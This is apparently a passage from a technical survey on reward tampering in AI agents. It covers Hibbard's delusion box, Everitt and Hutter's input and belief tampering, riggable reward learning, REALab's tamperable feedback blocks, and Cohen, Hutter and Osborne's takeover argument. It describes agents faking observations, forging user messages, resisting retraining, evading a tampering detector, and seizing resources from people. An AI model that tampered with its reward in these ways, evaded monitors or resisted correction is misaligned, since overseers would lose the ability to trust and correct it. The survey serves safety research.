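*Model-based Utility Functions* begins with Hibbard's introspection. He could not see his dogs as he wrote, but he was confident that they were resting in the kitchen and judged them reasonably happy. He based that judgement on a mental model built from earlier observations. Watching a film would not change his view of the dogs, because he knows that films are make-believe.

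His agent computes utility in two steps. It first takes its history h of actions and observations and looks for the program q₀ that best explains it, which is the program q with the highest value of

P(h | q) · ρ(q)

where ρ is a prior that favours short programs. It then computes utility from the hidden states of that program:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q₀) · u₀(h, z)

The sum runs over z, the possible sequences of hidden states, and u₀ gives the utility of each. Because h includes the agent's actions, an agent that has learned how the delusion box works can tell which observations it faked. The agent starts without a model of its environment, so Hibbard first has it act only to learn, then switches it to the model-based utility function.

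His main example is a world with three hidden on-off variables:

sₜ = rₜ₋₁ xor vₜ₋₁ with probability 0.99, and the opposite otherwise

rₜ = sₜ₋₁

vₜ = rₜ₋₁

"Xor" is true when exactly one of the two variables is true. The agent sees s and v but not r. Its delusion box lets it replace both readings with values of its choice. It earns 1 on each step where its guess matches r.

The designer cannot name r in the utility function, because the agent has yet to learn that r exists. The function therefore refers to "the environment variable that is not observed", and the agent has to find the variable in its model that fits this description. It can do so because the readings usually cycle through a sequence of seven steps, which two on-off variables cannot generate alone. If the agent fakes the readings for a few steps and then stops, the cycle usually resumes at the step it would have reached without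 the interference, so an unobserved variable must have kept advancing in the meantime.

The agent leaves the box off because it can then know r exactly, as the previous value of s. If it put the box on, it would have to extrapolate, and every unseen step would add a 1 per cent chance of an unpredictable change. Hibbard gives no figures for the loss, but his rules imply that the agent would guess r correctly 98 per cent of the time on the fourth blind step and about 66 per cent of the time after a hundred.

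In this proof, the agent avoids the box because it needs observations to learn about random events. Hibbard notes that in a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model has no further use for observations. Such an agent would neither gain nor lose anything by using the box.

### What the designer has to know

Hibbard acknowledges that his two examples do not prove that any broad class of agents avoids delusion. He also distinguishes three levels of prior knowledge about the environment. In chess, the designer knows the environment completely and can write the utility function directly into the model. In the physical world, the designer has some knowledge and can describe what matters, for example with "1 when John Smith is healthy". The agent must then find both John Smith and his health in a model that it built. If it finds no match, it fails or keeps learning. Hibbard considers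 a model-based utility function impossible when the designer has no prior knowledge. He does not think an ordinary reward signal solves this problem, because the designer needs considerable knowledge of the environment to be sure that the signal rewards what the agent should be doing.

Hibbard (2013) concedes in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that the approach also needs the learned model to be accurate. But he argues that an agent with an inaccurate model will have serious failures much simpler than wireheading. He gives the example that if he mistook a pistol on the table for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

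This reply addresses only models that make bad predictions. Even in a model that predicts every observation correctly, the best match for "John Smith's health" could be the display on his hospital monitor. An agent using that model would gain by tampering with the monitor.

### A camera that the agent can alter

In the 2021 revision of their paper, Everitt and Hutter model input tampering by giving the observation function a setting of its own:

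Oₜ = O(Sₜ; Θᴼₜ)

Rₜ = R(O₁, A₁, …, Oₜ, Aₜ; Θᴿₜ)

Here Sₜ contains the features of the world that matter for the task, such as the positions of the diamonds, and Θᴼₜ describes how those features appear in the observation. Θᴿₜ is the setting of the reward function, which the last section called Θₜ. Input tampering means moving Θᴼ outside its intended range.

The restriction to task-relevant features is essential because a camera with a photograph in front of it still works as before, showing whatever is there. The photograph changes only the relation between the real diamonds and the camera's image. As with the reward function, someone has to decide which parts of the world belong to S and which to Θᴼ.

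In the gridworld version, the agent sees only the four squares to its upper right, and the reward program counts the diamonds in the agent's latest view of the goal area. Two special tiles alter that view. Each visit to one of them adds a fake diamond to one of the four squares in the picture, and each visit to the other adds a fake rock. The fakes stay in the picture wherever the agent goes, like bits of paper taped to a lens. If the agent tries to add a fifth, they all disappear and its view is clear again. To get the most reward, the agent collects four fake diamonds and then walks to the goal area. The causal diagram contains the corresponding path:

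A₁ → Θᴼ₂ → O₂ → R₂

In this gridworld the agent and the reward program share one camera, so an agent that fakes the picture also blinds itself. In the diagram, a second path runs from the observation through the agent's next action to later reward:

O₂ → A₂ → R₃

This path gives the agent an incentive to keep the picture informative, which competes with its incentive to falsify the picture. The more the agent still needs to see, the stronger the incentive to keep the picture informative. On a small board whose layout it knows, the agent can find the goal area without looking, so this incentive is weak. An agent in unfamiliar surroundings loses more by covering its camera, but that loss shrinks as it learns its way around.

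When the agent and the reward program have separate cameras, the restraint disappears, because the agent can tape diamonds over the reward program's lens without blocking its own view. Everitt and Hutter therefore expect a stronger net incentive to tamper in such designs.

### Rewarding the whole history

One remedy uses the fact that the reward function may depend on everything the agent has done and observed, and not only on the latest picture. Suppose some deterministic policy π reliably does the task. The designer can then set

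Rₜ = 1 if Aₖ = π(O₁, A₁, …, Oₖ) for every step k up to t, and 0 otherwise

The agent receives reward only as long as it has done exactly what the policy π would do. Since π does the task, the agent receives no reward for visiting the tampering tiles. On Everitt and Hutter's board, such a function rewards an agent that takes one step up and one step right and then stops.

This construction proves that a suitable reward function exists, but it is nearly useless to a designer, because anyone who can write down π can program the agent to follow it without reinforcement learning. Designers usually want a function that detects when the task is done and leaves the agent to find a good way of doing it. In the gridworld, the program could do this by counting visits to the special tiles and subtracting the fake ones. That works because the designers know every way of altering the picture, which they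 are unlikely to know anywhere else.

The existence proof applies to random or unknown environments only if the agent's observations carry some information about the task, since otherwise no policy can do the task reliably. A history-based reward function also does not prevent its own replacement, because the old function no longer determines reward once a new one is in force. Everitt and Hutter suggest combining a history-based function with a remedy from the previous section, such as current-reward-function optimisation.

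### Rewarding the agent's beliefs

The other remedy develops Hibbard's idea. The designer makes the agent's belief state Bₜ, which its predictive model infers from its history, the input of the reward function:

Rₜ = R(Bₜ; Θᴿ)

Observations now affect the reward only by informing the agent's beliefs. An agent that adds four fake diamonds to its own view knows it did so, and its belief about the real diamond stays the same.

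But different predictive models may encode the same belief state differently. In Everitt and Hutter's example, an agent is 90 per cent sure that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2. One model may represent this as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9). If the reward function treats the first number as the probability of state 1, switching models reverses what it rewards, even though the world has not changed. Either further training or the agent itself can cause such a switch.

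An agent that plans for this kind of time-inconsistency has a reason to preserve its present predictive model Θᴾᴹ, along the path

A₁ → Θᴾᴹ₂ → A₂ → B₃ → R₃

A different model at step 2 would lead to actions that score worse under the agent's current model. The agent could also accept the new model and adjust the reward function to match. If it cannot do that, it has a motive to resist retraining, even when retraining would improve its predictions.

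For an agent that ignores time-inconsistency, the path disappears, which removes the motive to change or protect the model. For this argument, Everitt and Hutter assume that the reward function is fixed and that the predictive model is private, just as the reward function had to be private in the previous section.

### Why the agent does not deceive itself

Everitt and Hutter argued in 2019 that their agents have no reason to corrupt their own beliefs, even if those beliefs determine the reward, because the agents choose between plans according to what they believe *now* about future states of the world. An agent could corrupt its beliefs by erasing an inconvenient memory, or by otherwise convincing itself that the goal area is full of diamonds.

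Suppose an agent can either carry the diamond to the goal area, which it expects to succeed with probability 0.9, or alter its memory so that it will later be certain the diamond is there. Under its present beliefs, the chance of a diamond in the goal area is 0.9 with the first plan and 0 with the second, so it carries the diamond. An agent that ranked plans by its future confidence would compare 0.9 with 1 and alter its memory. To remove this incentive, the reward formula must use the belief state that the present model would infer from the predicted history, not the one the altered agent would actually have.

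A causal diagram supports the argument about memory tampering. In the diagram, I₂ is the information the agent will have at step 2, and it affects later reward only through the agent's own action A₂. The agent can therefore gain from influencing I₂ only by making it more informative. The diagram covers many but not all forms of belief tampering, and the argument concerns agents that plan with an explicit model. Everitt and Hutter say the question may be more subtle for agents without one.

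### Policies that exploit a learned model

Experiments with learned models seem to contradict this. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a neural network to imitate a scenario from the video game *Doom* in which the player survives by dodging monsters' fireballs. The network learned from 10,000 episodes of random play to predict the next compressed image and whether the player would die. They then trained a small controller entirely inside this simulation, with survival time as the reward.

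In early trials, the controller found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing. Sometimes, when a fireball began to form, the controller moved in a way that made it vanish. Neither is possible in the real game. The controller also had access to the network's internal state, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

They made the simulation harder to exploit by raising its "temperature", which controls how randomly it picks among the outcomes it considers possible. The table gives average survival in time steps, with a maximum of 2,100:

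| Temperature | In the simulation | In the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A random policy survives for 210 steps in the real game, slightly longer than the two controllers with almost perfect simulated scores. Exploits explain only part of the gap between their simulated and real scores. At a temperature of 0.10, the simulated monsters never fire, whatever the controller does, so it doesn't learn to dodge.

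Everitt and Hutter reconcile these results with their own argument by distinguishing two meanings of "agent". Their agent is the whole system, a world model and a planner that uses it, and that system gains nothing by falsifying its beliefs. In the *Doom* experiment, the agent is only the controller, and the world model is its environment. Because the controller is rewarded inside the model, it gains from the model's mistakes. But a designer deploys the whole system, and even without an incentive to corrupt its beliefs, that system can still choose plans that look good only because the beliefs are wrong.

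This way of training has since become standard. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) describes leading model-based methods as training policies on imagined sequences of events, scored by a learned reward model, without consulting the real environment during updates. *WoVR* (2026), which trains robot policies this way, reports that errors build up over long imagined sequences until the simulation shows success where the real robot would have failed, and training then rewards the hallucinated success. *WoVR* reduces the problem by starting many imagined sequences close to the decisive moments of a task, so errors have less time to build up.

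No realistic model seems to be free of such errors. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the real environment. The paper proves that a model is exploitable unless it ranks every pair correctly, provided that the agent may choose any policy, including those that change over time, and that neither the model nor the environment values all policies equally. The theorem does not show that training will find a wrongly ranked pair or that the loss would be large. The paper also derives a planning horizon within which the loss stays below a chosen size.

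Short horizons appear to help. *Dream-MPC* (2026), a method that plans only a few steps ahead and replans at every step, had small gaps between predicted and actual returns. That test covered a single task, swinging a two-link pendulum upright.

Everitt and Hutter suggest that exploiting a world model may be less dangerous than other forms of tampering, because it usually makes the agent ineffective, whereas an agent that tampers with its reward often remains capable. The *Doom* controllers are ineffective in this way, since they walk into fireballs. But an ineffective agent can still cause harm, as the example of the man who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer shows.

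### Belief-based rewards in an unknown environment

A belief state cannot contain more than the agent's history reveals. If the designer trains the predictive model to predict observations, representing progress on the task improves its predictions only if some possible future observation depends on that progress. The gridworld meets this condition because a fifth fake clears the view, and predicting what the agent would then see requires keeping track of the real diamond. If the fakes were permanent, no later observation would depend on the diamond once four of them covered the view, and the model could stop representing the diamond's location without making a wrong prediction. The designer can partly compensate by rewarding the agent only when its history makes it clear that the task is done. That gives the agent a reason to keep its view clear, but it works only where such histories are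 possible.

The reward function must also interpret the belief state correctly. In the gridworld, it has to respond to beliefs about real diamonds and ignore beliefs about fake ones. Otherwise, the agent can game it by entering a belief state that the function misinterprets. Everitt and Hutter point out that if an agent has no motive to alter its predictive model, the relation between world and belief state stays stable, so the belief states are interpretable "at least in principle". In an unknown environment, however, learning keeps changing the model, so a reward function that once interpreted the belief states correctly may misinterpret them after more training. The agent that ignores time-inconsistency does nothing to prevent this, while the agent that plans for it may block the training.

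For the reward program, the designer could take the easier option of having the agent judge all future states by the present version. The same approach would work for the sensors if the agent could apply the present observation function, O(·; Θᴼₜ), to future states. But unlike a reward program, the observation function takes a state of the world as input, and nobody can feed it a state that has not occurred. Everitt and Hutter add that the relation between world and sensor is usually very complex and outside the designer's control. The agent therefore has to rely on a learned approximation of the observation function, with whatever errors it contains.

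Designers can avoid this tampering during training if they can measure the true state themselves. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) examines small finite worlds in which an agent cares for a recipient and could falsify a report or hide an observation. The training signal depends on the recipient's actual state, so the agent gains nothing from tampering as long as reports make up only a limited share of the signal. This guarantee extends to new inputs only if they affect the agent's decisions through a correct description of who needs what. The paper leaves open whether a large model forms such a description internally.

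## 2020 to 2021: reward functions learned from feedback the agent can influence

An agent that ignores future changes to its reward function accepts corrections but doesn't plan for them, which is why it may start an unstoppable diamond machine. To plan for corrections, it has to treat its reward function as something it is still learning. This creates a new way to tamper. If an agent learns from people while it acts, and tries to score well on whatever reward function it ends up with, it can gain by steering the learning towards a function that is easy to satisfy.

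*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) mentions an algorithm that is supposed to ask a user for a secret password. The algorithm indirectly earns reward when the user enters the password correctly, so it has a reason to tell the user the password. Many systems avoid such problems by learning the reward function first and optimising it afterwards. Armstrong and colleagues study agents that do both at once.

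### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

In their model, the agent acts for a fixed number of steps, which produces a history h of actions and observations. A *learning process* is a rule that gives the probability P(R | h) of each candidate reward function R after each complete history. The value of a policy π is

V(π) = Σ P(h | π) · P(R | h) · R(h)

where the sum runs over histories and reward functions. The history h appears both as the thing that R scores and as the evidence for R, so an agent can raise V by improving the outcome or by changing the evidence.

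In the running example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. The reward function for becoming a banker gives 10 and the one for becoming a doctor gives 1, because banking is assumed to be the easier way to earn reward.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *uninfluenceable* if the environment μ settles how likely each reward function is, and the history only provides evidence about μ:

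P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

The agent's actions can change what it finds out about μ, but P(R | μ) doesn't depend on them. A process is *unriggable* if, from every point the agent can reach, the average reward function it expects to learn is the same for every policy. Otherwise the process is *riggable*.

Which of these applies to the child depends on what it believes about its parents:

- If it knows that they agree, but not on which career, the process is uninfluenceable. Asking either parent reveals the same fact.
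- If all four combinations of answers are equally likely, the process is unriggable, since either parent will say "banker" with probability one half. But it is influenceable. When the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child's choice of parent decides its career, so the environment alone does not.
- If it knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable. The child picks its own reward function by picking a parent.

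The rule for learning is the same in all three cases, but the child needs to know the environment to rig it. If the child could overhear both parents before asking, even the second case would become riggable, because the definition covers every point the agent can reach.

### What unriggable learning still allows

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still reward the wrong outcome. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black. One reward function rewards a win for white and the other a win for black, and the agent is supposed to get the one that matches its side. Before the toss, the agent can swap the reward functions without swapping the sides. Each function still has probability one half, so the process is unriggable. The agent makes the swap because it is then rewarded for losing, and losing on purpose is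 much easier than winning.

Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable process on a suitably large set of environments that makes the same predictions about observations and has the same expected reward function after every history. Both processes therefore lead to the same optimal behaviour. For the child who considers all four combinations equally likely, the replacement assigns these reward functions (B stands for the banker function and D for the doctor function):

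- both parents say "banker": 1.5 B − 0.5 D
- the parents disagree: 0.5 B + 0.5 D
- both say "doctor": 1.5 D − 0.5 B

If the mother says "banker", the first two situations are equally likely, and their average is exactly B. But a child who knew that both parents favoured banking would count success as a doctor as a loss, which neither parent asked for. The theorem also covers the chess player, so some uninfluenceable process leads to the same swap. Being uninfluenceable rules out steering, but it doesn't guarantee that the environment determines the reward function the designers intended.

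A riggable process can also lead an agent to choose an action that is worse under every reward function it might learn. Suppose the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", and that asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 under both reward functions. The child asks its mother, because it then learns the banker function and gets 10 − 1 = 9, whereas if it asked its father it would learn the doctor function and get 1. Yet asking the father gives more reward under either function, 10 rather than 9 under the banker function and 1 rather than 0 under the doctor function.

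An agent that plans optimally with an unriggable process never gives up reward with certainty in this way. With a riggable process, whether it does depends on the candidate reward functions. Armstrong and colleagues prove that for every riggable process, some choice of reward functions makes the optimal policy give up reward with certainty, even when the structure of the learning is unchanged.

### The counterfactual repair

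A designer can make any learning process uninfluenceable by changing what the agent is meant to learn. Armstrong and colleagues imagine telling an agent to maximise the reward function that will be in an envelope an hour from now. The agent can write that function itself. If it is instead told to maximise the function that would have been there had nobody switched the agent on, it gains nothing by writing one.

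Formally, the designer picks a default policy π₀ and defines

P(R | μ) = Σ P(h | π₀, μ) · P(R | h)

This is the probability that the original process would have arrived at R if the agent had followed π₀ in environment μ. The agent's actual actions do not affect this probability.

They tested this on a board with 12 squares. The father stands one square west of the agent's starting point and the mother two squares east. Money lies to the north, worth 10 to a banker, and a stethoscope to the south, worth 1 to a doctor. Each step costs 0.1. The default policy walks to the mother, so the counterfactual agent pursues whatever she would say. The standard agent follows the first parent it asks, and weighs both careers equally until then. After 1,000 runs of Q-learning in each setting, the agents' policies had these expected rewards:

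| What the parents will say | Standard agent's behaviour | Standard: by its own reckoning | Standard: by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" (known) | Asks the mother, takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" (known) | Asks nobody, takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, obeys him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
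| Parents agree, on either career | Asks the father, obeys him | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent makes a trip to hear an answer it already knows. In the second, it avoids asking because the answer would leave it with the less rewarding career. The setup favours the counterfactual agent, because Armstrong and colleagues count the mother's answer as correct and chose a default policy that asks her. The counterfactual agent can skip the visit in the first two rows because the agents also know the probability of each combination of answers.

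Armstrong and colleagues concede that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable. To make the process uninfluenceable, designers must define a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and what counts as a "parent".

### The same idea in causal diagrams

In *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms*, Armstrong (2020) translates between this model and Everitt and Hutter's causal diagrams. The diagrams split each observation into a state, which the reward function scores, and data, which the agent uses to estimate the reward function. The model's learning process corresponds to the agent's fixed rule for making that estimate. The model's environment μ corresponds to the ordinary environment together with the user's intended reward function, so what the user wants is treated as an unknown fact about the world.

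The translation is informal. In a comment on the post, Ryan Carey guesses how the two properties differ in causal terms. Learning would be uninfluenceable if the data had no effect on the reward function in any individual case, while unriggable learning would require only that the effects average out to zero. The chess player fits this reading, since its swap changes the reward function after every toss but does not change the average.

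Everitt and Hutter analyse two uninfluenceable designs, which differ in what the designer has to supply.

### Inferring the intended reward function

A *direct learning* agent tries to maximise the intended reward itself. The intended reward function Θ* is a hidden node in the diagram, and the user's data Dₜ are evidence about it. To evaluate a plan, the agent predicts the states and data that would follow, works out what it would believe about Θ* after seeing them, and scores the states by that belief. Everitt and Hutter warn against the shortcut of having the agent form a best guess from the data so far and use it for the whole future, because that produces a TI-unaware agent, which doesn't plan for what it will learn later.

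An agent that plans for what it will learn later has a reason to be careful. Suppose that starting the diamond machine is worth 10 if the user wants unlimited diamonds and −20 if he doesn't, and the agent considers both equally likely. Starting it now is worth −5 on average. If the agent first finds out what the user wants, and starts the machine only if he wants unlimited diamonds, it can expect 5, minus whatever it loses by waiting.

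The agent cannot change Θ*, but it can influence the data. Everitt and Hutter assume that the data affect neither the state of the world nor the reward directly, and that the intended reward function does not influence how the world changes. Every path from the data to reward then passes through the agent's later actions, so the agent's only possible instrumental goal for the data is to make them more informative about Θ*. As with current-reward-function optimisation, if the agent doesn't know the transition function, the result also requires that the unknown facts about the world not influence the data.

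The designer must specify two things in advance:

- a prior probability for each possible intended reward function
- a *likelihood*, which gives the probability of each piece of data for each intended reward function, state and action

Within the model, the agent cannot learn the likelihood from experience, because it never observes Θ* or the intended rewards. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the designer can derive the likelihood by assuming that the user acts more or less rationally, but that assumption does not cover data the agent has tampered with.

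The following example of what can go wrong is not from their paper. An agent thinks the user is equally likely to want rocks or diamonds, and its likelihood function gives every message from the user a 0.9 probability of being correct. If the agent forges a message asking for rocks, Bayes' rule raises its probability for rocks from 0.5 to 0.9. A correct likelihood function would leave it at 0.5, because the forged message would be the same whatever the user wanted.

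If the agent also uses this mistaken likelihood to predict messages, it has no motive for the forgery, since it expects only an even chance of a message asking for rocks. But if it has learned from experience that forging always produces that message, and still interprets messages by the same fixed likelihood, it can choose what it will later believe about the task. Everitt and Hutter's consistency rule of 2016 excluded this kind of mismatch between an agent's model of the world and its beliefs about the task. An agent that starts with little knowledge and improves only its model of the world could easily develop such a mismatch.

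A wrong likelihood can also make the agent dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. The incentive to gather information can be harmful too. Everitt and Hutter give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user to learn his preferences.

### Following what a safe policy would have led to

The other design applies the counterfactual repair to an implemented reward function that the user updates. The designer supplies a fixed policy, π_safe, that should have as little influence on the user as possible. To evaluate a plan, the agent takes three steps:

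1. It predicts the states and the updates that would follow from the plan.
2. From these it infers which updates the user would have made if π_safe had chosen all the actions.
3. It scores the *predicted* states by the *hypothetical* reward functions.

In the gridworld where a user corrects a faulty reward function, π_safe might walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how this user makes updates can predict that he would have set the function to reward diamonds if it had followed π_safe, so it collects diamonds. Under the same three conditions Everitt and Hutter set for current-reward-function agents, this agent's only possible instrumental goal for the actual reward function is to make it more informative about the hypothetical reward function.

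Everitt and Hutter argue that this design avoids having to specify a likelihood. The agent can learn how the user makes updates, as long as the same causal mechanisms operate in the actual and hypothetical worlds. But their pseudocode still takes as inputs a prior over intended reward functions and a predictive model that depends on those functions. The agent also cannot learn which policy is safe, because that is a judgement about what counts as undue influence. It never observes the hypothetical world, so it cannot directly check its predictions there.

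The agent may ignore a real update if the user would not have made it under π_safe. This is a serious drawback, since people often correct a system because of something it has just done. For example, if the agent floods the warehouse and π_safe would never have done so, the agent may ignore the correction that follows.

Neither design stops the agent from speeding up its learning by undesirable means, and both can require a lot of computation. Everitt and Hutter suggest making such an agent ignore future changes to its *learning process*, much as a TI-unaware agent ignores changes to its reward function. The agent could then plan for what it expects to learn without resisting a user who replaces the learning process. If the learning went wrong, the user could switch to a process that always returns the current reward function.

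### Feedback stored in movable blocks

These designs are hard to test in ordinary simulators, where the reward reaches the agent through a channel it cannot touch. Kumar and colleagues built REALab to remove that channel. Their formal model separates two jobs that a standard Markov decision process combines. The environment designer defines the intended reward, which serves only to evaluate the agent. The agent designer chooses a feedback function δ for the agent to learn from. At each step the agent takes an action and may also send a query, such as a question about some other action. The answer reaches the agent through the corruption function c:

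observed feedback = c(next state, query, δ(state, query))

In REALab, a simulated 3D world, the feedback passes through *registers*, physical objects that the agent can push or throw. The main type is a pair of blocks, and the number it stores is the distance between them along one axis. To write a number, the simulator moves the "offset" block to that distance from the "base" block's *original* position. To read it, the simulator measures the offset block's distance from the base block's *current* position. If the agent moves the offset block, only one reading is false, because the next write puts the block back. Moving the base block falsifies all later readings. For example, pushing it back by 10 units makes each one 10 too high.

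The experimenters don't have to program a list of tampering actions, because the physics of the blocks determines how an agent can tamper. They still know exactly which objects belong to the reward process, so tampering is easy to measure. Kumar and colleagues intend the platform as a unit test, a basic check that an agent design should pass before anyone uses it where tampering is possible.

### Decoupled approval

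Uesato and colleagues used REALab to test a training algorithm based on decoupled feedback, in which the agent receives feedback about something other than what it is doing. Their agents learn from *approval*, a score that a supervisor gives an action after considering its long-term consequences, so at each step the agent only has to pick the action with the highest expected approval, without adding up later rewards.

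Approval alone does not remove the incentive to tamper. If an action both earns a score and falsifies that score, training reinforces it. A supervisor could prevent this by scoring every proposed action before the agent carries it out, but somebody would then have to approve each step in real time. *Decoupled approval* achieves a similar effect without the wait. At each step in state s, the algorithm does the following:

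1. It draws an action a from the policy π, and independently draws a query k from the same policy.
2. The agent carries out a, which leads to the next state s′.
3. The supervisor scores k, and the agent receives the possibly corrupted score d.
4. The algorithm updates the policy's parameters θ by the rule θ ← θ + α · d · ∇ log π(k | s).

Here α is the step size, and the gradient ∇ log π(k | s) points in the direction that makes k more probable. So a high score makes the *queried* action more likely, regardless of which action the agent took.

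The proof assumes that corruption adds a number to the score that depends on the state the agent has reached but not on the query:

d = δ(s, k) + c(s′)

Because a and k are independent draws, the average contribution of the corruption to the update is

E[c(s′)] · E[∇ log π(k | s)]

The second factor is zero. Probabilities add up to 1, so making one action more likely makes others less likely, and on average these changes cancel. So the expected update is the same as without corruption.

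In one test world, the agent has two actions. The desired action earns an approval of 1, while the corrupting action earns 0 but adds 10 to the feedback. An ordinary approval agent receives feedback of 1 after the desired action and 10 after the corrupting one, so it learns to tamper. With decoupled approval, if the policy picks each action half the time, corruption adds an average of 5 to the feedback on either action. The desired action then scores 6 on average and the corrupting one 5, which preserves the true difference of 1.

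Decoupled approval requires no model of the environment from the agent, but it requires the supervisor to know the environment. The supervisor doesn't have to recognise tampering, but has to be able to judge an action by its eventual results, even when the agent never takes that action.

### Tampering through a common cause

Decoupling is easy to get wrong. Uesato and colleagues also adapted Q-learning, but when they only drew the query and the action independently, the agent often still learned to tamper. Its value estimates change during training, and whenever they are highest for the corrupting action, the agent both takes that action and asks about it more often. It therefore tends to ask about tampering when tampering has raised the feedback. The query does not affect the corruption, but the two are correlated because both depend on the policy.

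They corrected this by making each update larger in proportion to how rarely the agent makes that query. In 100 runs of the two-action world with random starting values, the corrected algorithm favoured the desired action more than 80 per cent of the time in 98 runs. The uncorrected algorithm did so in 15 runs, and ordinary approval-based Q-learning did so in none. All three algorithms learn from the same approval function, so analysing the objective alone would not have revealed the difference.

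### Results in REALab

The main REALab task was to collect apples. Small apples gave a reward of 1, and a large apple worth 10 lay behind a door that opened when the agent stood on a sensor. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10. They used a neural network instead of a human supervisor. The network was trained with secure access to the true rewards and did not account for tampering.

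| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average intended return |
|---|---|---|
| Secure reward channel, for comparison | 6% | 14.8 |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning, uncorrected | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
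| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |

The agent with a secure channel had nothing to gain from disturbing the blocks, so its 6 per cent rate indicates how often an agent disturbs them without an incentive. The policy-gradient version of decoupled approval, which uses the update rule above, matched this rate.

Much of the improvement over standard reinforcement learning came from using approval feedback, even without decoupling. Ordinary approval agents tampered when they came across a register on their way to the apples, but they did not seek one out because they did not plan for later feedback. Decoupling reduced tampering further. Its effect on return is less certain for the policy-gradient agents, because the 0.3 difference is within the variation between training runs and Uesato and colleagues averaged only two runs per agent.

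When tested on a standard agent that was not used to train it, the tampering detector caught every episode that involved tampering. But an agent trained against the detector learned to spin between the two blocks and move each a little at a time. In 46 per cent of episodes, this agent tampered without setting off the detector.

### When corruption depends on the question

Uesato and colleagues consider their assumption about corruption too strong for many real settings, and say it may not hold in REALab either. It fails for what they call *self-aggrandizing* actions, which raise the feedback specifically for queries about those same actions. For example, a personal assistant might persuade its user that persuasion is good.

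The two-action world shows the effect if the corrupting action adds 10 only to queries about itself. This variant is an illustration that Uesato and colleagues did not test. If the agent takes the corrupting action with probability p, queries about that action score 10p on average, while queries about the desired action score 1. Below p = 0.1, training still favours the desired action. Above 0.1, training makes the corrupting action more likely, which raises its score further. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a guarantee may still hold if such actions are rare enough at every step, but they do not prove it.

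Whether agents tamper also depends on how the supervisor is trained. In a second REALab task, where the agent had to collect some objects and avoid others, an approval network that took no account of tampering often tampered itself, and so did the agents trained on its scores. Uesato and colleagues therefore trained the network to avoid tampering, using direct access to the true and observed rewards. All the approval agents then tampered in only 1 to 3 per cent of episodes, and decoupling made no clear difference.

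## 2019 to 2026: agents that must work out what their reward depends on

The designs described so far give the agent help, such as a reward program to query, a rule for interpreting messages, or a supervisor who already knows which actions are good. An agent without such help has to work out what its reward depends on from the rewards it has received. In *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue that past rewards cannot settle this question, and that a sufficiently capable agent will therefore run an experiment to find out, which is itself an act of tampering.

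### A magic box and a camera

Cohen and Hutter explain the argument in an article for The Decoder. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that says how good the world is. A camera films the display, and the agent's reward is the number the camera sees. After a while the agent has plenty of data, and two hypotheses fit all of it:

- Reward equals the number on the box.
- Reward equals the number the camera sees.

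Both hypotheses make the same predictions as long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, so the agent cannot tell them apart by continuing to do its task as intended. But it can test them by holding a piece of paper in front of the camera. Suppose the box shows 0.5 and the paper shows 1. If the agent receives a reward of 1, the hypothesis about the box is false. No such test can count against the hypothesis about the camera, because the agent's reward is always what the camera delivers. From then on, the agent tries to control what the camera sees.

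The agent with the camera maximises observed reward, whereas the robot in the corrupt-reward decision process was supposed to maximise an intended reward it never saw. The agent can therefore use the piece of paper to learn clearly what its reward depends on, but not what the designers wanted.

Cohen and Hutter then argue that such an agent would endanger people. It acts to keep a 1 in front of the camera for as long as possible, and it can always use more energy to reduce the risk that an asteroid, a cosmic ray or a person damages the camera. It would therefore compete with humanity for all the usable energy on Earth, and if it won, people would have none left to live on.

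### What a test costs

Whether the agent runs the test depends on the stakes. The following figures are an illustration and do not come from the 2022 paper. An agent has 100 steps left and earns 0.5 a step by doing its task. An attempt at tampering takes one step, which earns nothing. If the attempt works, the agent earns 1 on each of the other 99 steps. If it fails, the agent goes back to its task. With p as the probability that the agent gives to success, it expects:

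Task only: 100 · 0.5 = 50

One attempt: 99 · p + 49.5 · (1 − p) = 49.5 + 49.5 · p

The attempt is worthwhile when p is above 0.5 / 49.5, or about 1 per cent. Ring and Orseau's argument required a probability of two thirds for a reward-seeking agent with the same average reward of 0.5. They compared using the delusion box with leaving it alone, and did not consider trying it once and then returning to the task.

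If the operators instead end all reward after a failed attempt, the agent expects 99 · p from trying, which beats 50 only if p is above about 50 per cent. With n steps left and no punishment for failure, the threshold is 1 / (n − 1), which is 10 per cent for an agent with 11 steps left. An agent with two steps left can never gain by trying.

### Six assumptions and their weak points

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue from six assumptions. Under the first four, the agent has a reason to run the test and act on the result. The last two concern whether those actions can succeed.

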